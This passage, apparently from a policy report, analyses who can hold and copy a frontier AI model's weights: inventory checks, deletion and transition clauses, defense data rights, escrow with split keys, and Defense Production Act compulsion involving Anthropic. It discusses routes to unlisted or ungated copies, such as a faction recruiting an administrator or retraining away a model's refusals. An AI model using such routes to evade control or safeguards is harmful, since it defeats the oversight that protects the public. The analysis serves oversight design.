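Testing the listed copies more thoroughly wouldn't find the unlisted eighth copy, because it is on a disk the inspector would never check. If the contractor has 2,000 storage volumes and the inspector picks 200 at random, there is a 10 percent chance of including the one with that copy. Software could search all 2,000 for large files, but engineers often split weights into parts of a few gigabytes each, so it would also have to look for groups of files. Checking the logs may be quicker. If they record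 every full read of the weights, the inspector can look for a read whose destination isn't in the inventory.

The logs help only if the contractor kept them from the fourth month, and the search covers only machines the inspector may access.

The certificate is still worth having because it gives a named person a reason to search before signing and exposes them to prosecution if they deliberately lie. But it proves nothing about copies the signer didn't know about. A manager who signs without knowing about the eighth copy hasn't broken the law against false statements, which punishes only knowing falsehoods.

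### Deletion rights as an off switch

A strong deletion clause could also harm the customer. Sources told CBS News in March that the military was using Claude in the war on Iran. If a vendor in that position declared a breach and demanded that the contractor erase the weights within five days, the contractor's lawyers might advise complying to avoid a lawsuit, even though the vendor had no access to the model. The contract would then give the vendor roughly the equivalent of the technical off switch that Michael had wrongly accused Anthropic of having.

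Nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic tried this, and Amodei had offered to help with a transition. Hegseth still announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it wasn't helpful. Trump would have had less reason to threaten Anthropic if the contract had set out the vendor's duties during a transition.

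Customers can lose access to a hosted model even when they are not involved in a dispute. In June, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government put export controls on them, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. By July 1, the company was expected to restore them with the Commerce Department's permission, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Because the government caused the interruption, it is poor evidence that vendors will cut customers off in a dispute, but it does show that a hosted service can stop suddenly.

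A transition period would protect the customer from both kinds of interruption, as far as the law allowed the vendor to continue. During that time, the vendor would let approved instances run, and the customer would keep the existing safeguards and usage limits. If the vendor believed the customer was seriously misusing the model, it could ask a court to stop the misuse, but it couldn't order immediate deletion itself.

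The Pentagon's first 180-day deadline was about a month too short, even under heavy political pressure, which gives a rough idea of how long the period should be. A contract could allow 180 days and one 90-day extension, limited to named systems and approved by someone outside the program that wants it. Michael told reporters it had been a mistake to rely on only one model. An agency with a second model already approved could manage with a shorter period.

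The operator could have 30 days to erase the weights after the last approved instance stops, so that it can switch back if it needs to. If a court needs the model as evidence, the operator could keep one encrypted copy while someone else holds the key.

The contract should also forbid new copies during the transition, except scheduled backups that are recorded in the inventory. As work moves to the new model, the old one's accelerators become idle and fewer people watch its logs, so a faction could start an extra instance more easily then than during normal use.

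## Licenses, escrow and compulsion: how a government can obtain its own copy

A deletion clause matters only if the customer received the weights. A government can get them by agreement with the vendor, from a third party that releases them if the vendor fails, or by legal force. An agency that would accept any capable model can also download one whose developer publishes the weights. Such models often come with their own terms on commercial use and redistribution, according to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley.

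### What a defense license covers

In US defense purchasing, the company that creates software normally keeps ownership of it, and the government buys a license. This is true even when the government gets the broadest license, according to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). For products developed for the military under ordinary contracts, the default license depends mainly on who paid for development.

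| License | When it applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use it, change it and share it with anyone |
| Government purpose rights | Both sides paid | Use it freely inside the government, and share it with outsiders for government work |
| Restricted rights in software, or limited rights in technical data | The company paid | Use it within tight limits, generally without passing it to a competitor |
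| Specially negotiated license | Both sides want something else | Whatever they agree |
| Commercial license | The software is a commercial product | What the vendor's license allows, with changes if it conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs |

Restricted rights come closest to a limit on copies of a model. The standard definition has long let the government run a program on one computer at a time and make only the copies it needs for backup, archiving or modification. But the definition applies to noncommercial software, and a company that sells its model to the public will call the model commercial. For commercial software, the defense rules contain a policy but no standard clause, so the number of copies depends on the written agreement between the two sides. Claude Gov is harder to classify than the public Claude, because the government could argue that a model tailored to national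 security users is no longer a commercial product.

None of these defaults applies to an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside the standard procurement rules. The Pentagon announced its June 2025 award to OpenAI as an agreement of this kind. The government gets only the rights written into such an agreement. Money it spends under one doesn't count as government funding under the usual test, even if the project later moves to an ordinary contract. The Pentagon could therefore spend the full $200 million with a vendor and have no default claim to the resulting weights.

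### Are weights software or data?

The defense rules define a computer program as instructions that make a computer perform an operation, and they treat databases separately. Weights fit neither description well. They are numbers, and as Cooley notes, they need a separate software platform to run. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) list weights and source code as different components in their taxonomy of AI openness. The Pentagon's August 2025 supplement on AI purchases, quoted in Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, includes weights, biases and other parameters in its list of "model data".

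The government's rights could depend on whether weights count as commercial software or technical data. If they are commercial software, the government gets the vendor's license and any additional rights it negotiates. If they are technical data, the government can claim broad rights in whatever is necessary to operate, maintain or install a product, regardless of who paid to develop it. A government lawyer could argue that weights meet this test because a model can't operate without them.

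This argument seems weak. The category exists so that soldiers can get manuals and repair instructions, whereas the weights are the product itself. The rule also excludes detailed manufacturing data, which a company can usually withhold if it paid for the development. Weights resemble that data at least as much as they resemble a manual. It would still be better not to leave the question to a judge in the middle of a dispute, and a contract can avoid that by naming the weights and stating whether the government gets them.

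Government-funded fine-tuning complicates the classification further. The defense rules are meant to assign rights to the smallest part of a system that can practicably be separated, so the government could have unlimited rights in a component it paid for and restricted rights in another. The guidebook calls the result "Swiss cheese" data rights. Low-rank adaptation suits this approach because it keeps an agency's changes in a small, separate file. If the engineers instead merge the changes into a single new weights file, the two parts can no longer be separated, and a few million dollars of tuning could become the basis for a claim on a model that cost hundreds of millions. The guidebook warns against this sort of outcome, in which one party invests very little and gains the benefit of the other's investment.

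### Why a right to use the model doesn't bring the file

Even when the government has paid for all the development, its rights are "useless without delivery", in the guidebook's phrase. The license and the delivery requirement are separate terms. A program office has to put each item it wants on the contract's list of deliverables, and paying for the work doesn't entitle it to demand an omitted item later. An agency might therefore have permission to use a hosted model for any lawful purpose until the contract ends, but no right to receive any of the weights.

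The Pentagon learned this from buying aircraft. Trope recounts a 2006 report in which the Government Accountability Office found that the Air Force wanted its own depots to maintain the C-17 transport plane but lacked the necessary rights to technical data, and some suppliers declined to provide the data. The military now tells its buyers to settle such matters while several companies are still competing for the contract, because the vendor has less reason to agree after the award. If the vendor marks an item as restricted, the government must respect the marking until the two sides resolve the dispute, even if the marking turns out to be unjustified.

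The August 2025 supplement applies the same lesson to AI. It tells program offices that expect to retrain models or move them between platforms to plan how they will secure rights to the weights. The possible goals it lists include avoiding dependence on a contractor and transfer to other government platforms and coalition partners. Each transfer would create another copy, and an ally's copy would be beyond the reach of a US inspector general.

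By Trope's count, the fifteen-page supplement mentions retraining nine times, but it doesn't specify who would do it, which Trope considers the central omission. An agency could need retraining for a modest reason, such as a new type of sensor image. But a right to retrain the model, if the license doesn't limit its purpose, would also let the agency train away the model's refusals. Trope also points out that if the government buys AI as a service, it may not be able to do anything to the model directly.

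A specially negotiated license could cover most of this. It could require delivery of one encrypted file to a named machine and list the purposes for which anyone may retrain the model. Those terms would be specific enough for lawyers and auditors to check.

### How escrow works

Software escrow began as protection for customers who depend on a small supplier. A neutral company keeps a copy of the source code, which the customer doesn't receive unless the supplier goes out of business.

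1. **Deposit.** The vendor, the customer and the escrow agent sign an agreement that lists what the vendor must deposit and how often. The vendor then hands over the material.
2. **Verification.** The agent, or a specialist it hires, checks the deposit. A basic check confirms that the files are present and readable. A thorough one builds the software from the deposited code and tests whether it works.
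3. **Release conditions.** The agreement names the events that entitle the customer to the deposit, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or the end of support. If the customer reports one, the vendor usually gets some time to object.
4. **Release.** If the vendor doesn't object, or an arbitrator rejects the objection, the agent sends the deposit to the customer, which may use it only as the license allows.

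Commercial escrow for AI models already exists. The escrow company Codekeeper offers to hold models, fine-tuning data and prompt libraries, and warns that standard agreements don't typically address such items. Its offer isn't evidence that any frontier vendor has deposited weights for a government.

A frontier model would change the verification step most. To confirm that the weights work, someone has to load them on a server full of accelerators, run a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with the vendor's own. Whoever controls that server may have access to the decrypted weights during the test, so a careless check could create an unauthorized copy. To reduce that risk, the tester could work at the vendor's site or use sealed hardware. The deposit also needs to include the whole safety stack and the software that runs the model. Otherwise, when the deposit is released, the customer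 could run the model only without its classifiers.

### Depositing the file or only the key

The vendor can deposit the weights themselves, or it can give the customer an encrypted file and deposit only the key.

An escrow agent that holds readable weights needs security strong enough to protect them. Its administrators become another small group that could run an ungated copy if they obtained the hardware, and foreign spies gain another target. The advantage is that the customer has nothing to copy before the release and only one known file to account for afterward.

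A key deposit is simpler to guard, since the agent can't run anything with the key alone. The customer can have the model working soon after the key is released because the large file is already on site. But staff may have made many copies of the encrypted file by then, and the key makes every copy readable. Nobody can reliably take the key back. A vendor could also encrypt an update with a new key and forget to deposit that key, and the customer might not find out until it needed the model. Regular tests of the deposited key against the current file would catch that.

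The key deposit is probably better for a classified site with its own machines, because the site can already store the file securely and a small key is easy to divide among several people. A customer of a hosted service has no file to decrypt, so a deposited key would be useless.

### Three of five key holders

A key can be split so that no one person can release it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The key is treated as a number *K*, and a computer picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, to make a curve:

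f(x) = K + ax + bx² (mod p).

Here *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on up to holder 5. Three points determine the curve and therefore *K*. With only two points, each possible value of *K* still fits exactly one curve, so two holders together learn nothing about the key.

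With toy numbers, let *p* = 17, *K* = 6, *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. The five shares are 12, 3, 13, 8 and 5. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with the formula

K = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 9 + 13 = 40,

which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 17. A real key would use a prime number with dozens of digits.

The five shares could go to two executive officials, the vendor, an inspector general and someone appointed by the legislature. There are ten possible groups of three.

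| Members | Number of trios |
|---|---|
| Both executive officials and one other holder | 3 |
| One executive official and two other holders | 6 |
| The vendor, the inspector general and the legislative appointee | 1 |

Every group of three holders includes someone other than the executive's own people, so the president's officials need to persuade at least one other holder. Any three holders can also block a release by refusing, so the vendor, the inspector general and the legislative appointee can together stop one.

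Then the president dismisses the inspector general and installs a loyalist. There are still ten trios, but one of them now consists of two executive officials and their ally. That trio can approve the release even if the vendor and the legislative appointee both refuse.

The replacement is plausible. Inspectors general are formally part of the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in a single night in January 2025. The method checks only the number of shares, so the contract has to ensure that the people holding them are independent of one another.

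Raising the threshold to four would mean that the three loyal holders needed another holder to agree. It would also let any two holders block a release, and if the vendor had gone bankrupt and lost its share, all four remaining holders would have to agree. A better design is to encrypt the weights twice, with one key for the executive's holders and another for a group that the executive can't appoint or dismiss. The president's loyalists could then open only one layer, however many of them there were. The outside group should have several members and need only a majority, so that one absence doesn't leave a military system without its model.

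The contract should have a separate rule for turnover among the holders. A dismissed inspector general who kept a share could still use it, and a successor would inherit a share left in the office safe. The holders can issue new shares and destroy the old ones, and the contract should require the outside members to take part each time they do.

### Release conditions that a government could trigger itself

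A sound escrow agreement protects an agency's continuity of service, so the agency has less reason to demand readable weights on the first day. How well this works depends on whether someone other than the agency decides whether a release condition has occurred.

| Release condition | Who can confirm it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor is liquidated and no successor takes over its contracts | A bankruptcy court | The government may have caused the failure |
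| The vendor stops supporting the version, after agreed notice | Anyone who reads the notice | Small |
| The hosted service is down for 30 days | Both sides' records | The government may have caused the outage |
| A court finds that the vendor wrongly cut off service | A judge | Delay |
| The agency declares the vendor in breach | The agency | An argument over permitted uses becomes a way to get the weights |
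| The president declares an emergency | The president | The person who wants the weights decides when to release them |

A government could trigger the condition about outages by causing an outage itself. In June, export controls made Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, and the Commerce Department kept the controls in place for almost 20 days, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). If an escrow agreement had promised the government the weights after 14 days without service, that outage would have met the condition.

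Even bankruptcy carries some risk as a release condition, because the government could cause it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's measures against Anthropic threatened to cripple the company. An escrow clause should therefore exclude any failure caused by the government's own orders and let a court decide disputed cases.

The escrow arrangement should also limit what the agency receives. The holders could release the key only to sealed hardware, which would keep the model running with its safeguards in place. If the agency later needed to alter the model, it could ask the holders again and give its reasons.

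All of this applies only to a party that doesn't yet have a usable copy. The platform that ran Claude Gov for the Pentagon had to decrypt the weights to run them, so splitting a spare decryption key among five people would not have slowed down an administrator there. The vendor also keeps its original, with or without an escrow agreement.

### The Defense Production Act and the threat to Anthropic

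A government can also try to obtain the vendor's original by legal compulsion. In his ultimatum to Anthropic on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that, as an alternative to the supply chain label, he might declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide its services without its restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to turn private industry to military needs. Title I contains its strongest powers, two of which Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The priority power lets the president put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, and the military uses it routinely. The much broader power to compel contracts and allocate goods lets him "require acceptance and performance" of an order, and distribute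 materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents used this second power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have rarely had to define its limits.

Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* cites some experts who said that using the Defense Production Act to remove a supplier's safety terms would have been unprecedented. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress hadn't passed the law to help officials "extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim also warned in a joint statement that using the Act this way would shatter bipartisan support for it, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

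The threat conflicted with the other penalty, because a company can hardly be both so essential that the government must force it to sell and so dangerous that nobody in the government may buy from it. Both Rozenshtein and the California court noted the contradiction. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favor of the designation by the end of that week. As a result, no court has ruled on whether the Act could have worked.

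### New terms, a retrained model or the file itself

Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether the government can use the Act to require a company to supply a product it doesn't normally make, and on whether a particular demand is for such a product.

His reading of the power itself relies on James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Baker notes that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make companies accept orders for unfamiliar products. He thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly in the law, and it didn't. Commerce Department regulations give this view some support, because they let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court's reluctance to find vast powers in vague statutes, most recently in the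 emergency tariffs case, also favors the narrow reading.

Hegseth probably wanted the contract's restrictions dropped. The government could argue that Claude without a usage policy is the same product on different terms, since the weights would not change. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it offers no unrestricted version to anyone. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly toward the government because the Act lets the president attach conditions when he allocates services.

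A Claude retrained to drop its refusals looks much more like a new product. The government would have one textual argument, because the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused because Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. The Pentagon's position would be stronger because the FBI relied on an older and vaguer statute, but judges might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that training decisions are a form of editing, so an order to retrain would force the company to express values it rejects. Courts haven't settled that question.

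Rozenshtein doesn't treat handing over the weights as a separate demand, but his test applies to it, and the answer may depend on what the vendor has sold before. A company that has sold only hosted access can say that it doesn't supply weights. Anthropic provides models to the Pentagon or its contractors, and OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos, so both would find that harder to say. They could still reply that they supply the weights only under a license and to particular machines. Vendors that want to keep this defense have a reason to deliver models in sealed form and to describe the product that way in the contract.

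Vendors could also argue from the Act's history. One title of the original law let the president requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A permanent transfer of a company's most valuable file, with the right to alter it, looks a lot like requisition. The government would answer that it was placing an order and paying for it, which Title I still allows.

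Title I also has a condition that fits software poorly. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Aluminum used in a bomber is no longer available to civilian buyers, but a weights file can be copied in minutes without interrupting service to any civilian customer. The accelerators that run the model are scarce, so this condition seems easier to meet for computing time than for the weights.

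Of these demands, the one for the weights file matters most for custody. Once the government has readable weights, it doesn't need Anthropic to agree to new terms, and it can hire other people to do the retraining. It would still depend on Anthropic for the next model.

### What a contract can do against a statute

A contracting officer can't waive powers that Congress gave the president, so a promise never to invoke the Defense Production Act would give the vendor little protection. The vendor's ordinary remedies are also weak. When the US government infringes a copyright, federal law generally lets the owner sue only for money, and contract claims against the government usually end in money too. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

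Trope explains that the standard disputes clause in ordinary federal contracts also requires a contractor to keep working and obey the contracting officer's decisions while a claim is pending. A vendor that suspected misuse and stopped its service could therefore be in breach. "Other transaction" agreements don't have to contain that clause, so a vendor negotiating one may be able to reserve the right to suspend service.

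Section 707 of the Act shields people from damages for complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the government ordered the cloud company, rather than the vendor, to copy the weights, the vendor could recover nothing from the cloud company, even with an excellent contract. The main powers in Title I lapse unless Congress renews them, but section 707 doesn't, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

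A contract can still make compulsion slower and more visible. The most useful step is to ensure that the operator can't decrypt the weights outside approved hardware. A government that ordered the operator to hand them over would then get only an encrypted file and would have to turn to the vendor, which has the strongest reason to resist. Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, expects a vendor in that position to comply under protest, because refusal can bring criminal penalties, and to ask a court for a temporary restraining order within days. That works reasonably well for a demand to change terms, because a judge can reverse the change, but returning a weights file after a week doesn't erase any copies made in the meantime.

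The contract should therefore require the operator to tell the vendor about any order to copy the weights before it complies, unless the law forbids this, and to tell the inspector general in every case. A notice sent the next morning would be too late to stop the copying. The contract could also provide that a compelled copy goes into the same inventory as the others, with the same logging and a deletion date. A court might not enforce all these terms against the government, but a judge drafting a temporary order would at least have workable conditions to adopt.

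Consistent terms help a vendor as well. The regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer that won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale", again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic had kept its two limits in every version of its Pentagon policy, which would support a claim that they were part of the product. A vendor that had waived such limits for one agency would have trouble making that claim to another.

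Governments can also put pressure on a vendor without settling what the Act allows. To get the June export controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to its frontier models before release and to set aside computing power for joint research, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so. The firm's account does not suggest that the deal included handing over weights. But a vendor that had just lost two products for almost three weeks would find it hard to refuse a further request, and its contracts gave other customers no say in the matter.

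Compulsion of this kind is mostly useful to the government as an institution. Someone with legal authority must sign a formal order, and the company's lawyers will read it. A faction within the government that wanted a secret copy would do better to recruit an administrator, unless the faction included the official who signs the orders and could classify them.

Congress could settle some of these questions. It has repeatedly extended the Defense Production Act for short periods, and the main powers lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends them to December 11, 2026. It is part of a stopgap spending law that the president signed in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to advance H.R.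 7688, which would renew the powers until 2031 but let the president use the priority powers only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

That would have complicated Hegseth's threat, though perhaps only slightly, because the president can declare a national emergency with a signature. A narrower amendment would do more to address who can hold the weights. Congress could specify whether Title I covers model weights and, if it does, require a court's approval before anyone copies them.
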